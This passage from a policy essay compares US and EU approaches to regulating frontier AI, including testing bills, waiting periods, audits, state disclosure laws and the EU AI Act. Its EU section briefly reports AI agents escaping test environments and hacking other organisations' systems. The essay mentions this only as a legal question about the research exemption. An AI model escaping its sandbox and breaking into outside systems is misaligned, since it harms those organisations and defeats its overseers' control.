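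In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a milder measure than the licensing body they had suggested two years earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Deploying such a model without taking part would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a company whose model did badly could still release it unless Congress made a further rule.

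The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, the department would have to suggest ways of managing or preventing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. The bill is close to the provisional view of licensing, though it lets deployment continue while the department investigates.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and Anthropic's statement on the export controls asked that this follow a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that the government also be able to block risky training. Amodei's essay called for outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

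Amodei opposes a general pause, so these proposals assume that development should continue, though more slowly. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months and cut the pace by a third if the company could do no useful work on the next model during the wait. In practice its engineers would keep working, so the effect would be smaller.

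The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would rely on transparency, independent audits and security testing. Ball thinks it is very similar to the proposal in *What Should Be Done*, under which private auditors would check whether companies followed their own safety plans. Ball admits that this sounds like letting companies assess themselves, but thinks nobody else yet knows enough to write better plans. He hopes that auditors could develop common standards after a few years.

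Other proposals would give the government more direct control. The bill gaining support among Democrats in November would require permission to train a model, which is licensing in the strict sense. The Center for American Progress also cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced by August, as early attempts to deal with dangerous models and the president's power over them.

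### State laws and the European Union

California and New York passed laws in 2025, and Illinois in 2026, that require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A company in these states needs no permission to train or release a model. It largely writes its own safety standard, and the public can judge whether that standard looks serious.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, is stricter but doesn't require a license for frontier models either. Developers can sell them in Europe without waiting for approval. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

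The Commission can step in afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must give reasons for its decisions, and the developer can challenge them in the EU's courts. On paper, the European system has the authority, the duty to give reasons and the right of appeal that the American one lacked.

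The Act's weak point is that it does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. This became a practical problem when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

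The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. If an agent escapes during a laboratory test and breaks into a real company's computers, the test may still fall outside that definition, because nobody intended the escape. A court could therefore decide that the exemption covers the accident, even though a planned trial of the same agent outside the laboratory would have had to follow the rules. That would be an odd result for a safety law, but it follows from the choice to regulate products and not research.

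### Comparing the assumptions

| Rule or proposal | Activity covered | Default when evidence is lacking | Who decides | Published standard? | Assumed view of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review system | Release of closed models with dangerous abilities | Release on paper, delay in June 2026 | The NSA on coverage, several officials on review | No | It should go ahead quickly, with checks on security |
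| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development | Stop | Congress on the ban, federal officials on later approvals | A definition of superintelligence | Superintelligence should never exist, and other advanced AI needs approval |
| Amodei's November proposal | Training, and use of new models to build others | Wait, and stop if the government blocks the run | The government, with outside testers | Anthropic wants one in statute | It should continue at a slower pace |
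| Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Deployment | Release after taking the tests | The Department of Energy runs the tests | No pass mark, and some tests classified | Undecided, with officials to advise Congress |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers' safety practices | Continue | Independent auditors check | Developers' published plans, at first | Acceptable if companies can show their work |
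| State disclosure laws | Developers' safety plans | Continue | Mainly the developer | The developer's own plan | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act | Models on the European market | Release until the Commission acts | The Commission, subject to the courts | Yes, in the Act and a code of practice | Welcome if trustworthy |

The state laws, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the draft from Obernolte and Trahan regulate frontier AI development without justifying it. A prohibitionist could vote for any of them without conceding that the activity should exist. But by default, they let development continue while people argue about whether it should.

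The EU AI Act's assumptions are harder to identify. One of its stated aims is to promote the use of trustworthy AI, but its duties to test models and report incidents would make sense without that aim. It also bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, in which authorities or companies treat people worse because of unrelated behaviour. European legislators banned these uses but did not ban building frontier models. That suggests they accepted the activity, though it isn't an argument that they were right to.

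Executive Order 14409 and Amodei's proposal both assume that development should continue, but neither set of rules depends entirely on that assumption. A legislature that thought frontier AI was a mistake but couldn't stop it might adopt the same tests and waiting periods as a second-best option. But it would probably want them to cover internal use too, which the June order leaves out.

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is meant to settle both what the rules should be and whether the activity should exist, and only for superintelligence. Its ban assumes that superintelligence is too dangerous or otherwise wrong to build. For other advanced AI, the bill's pause implies suspicion, but the approvals that follow could imply anything from reluctant tolerance to support. As with the two kinds of prohibition in German law, much would depend on whether a developer that met every condition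 had a right to approval. If it did, Congress would in effect have accepted the activity. Otherwise, officials would keep deciding, one model at a time, whether it should happen, and they would need stronger democratic authority for that than for checking a company's security.
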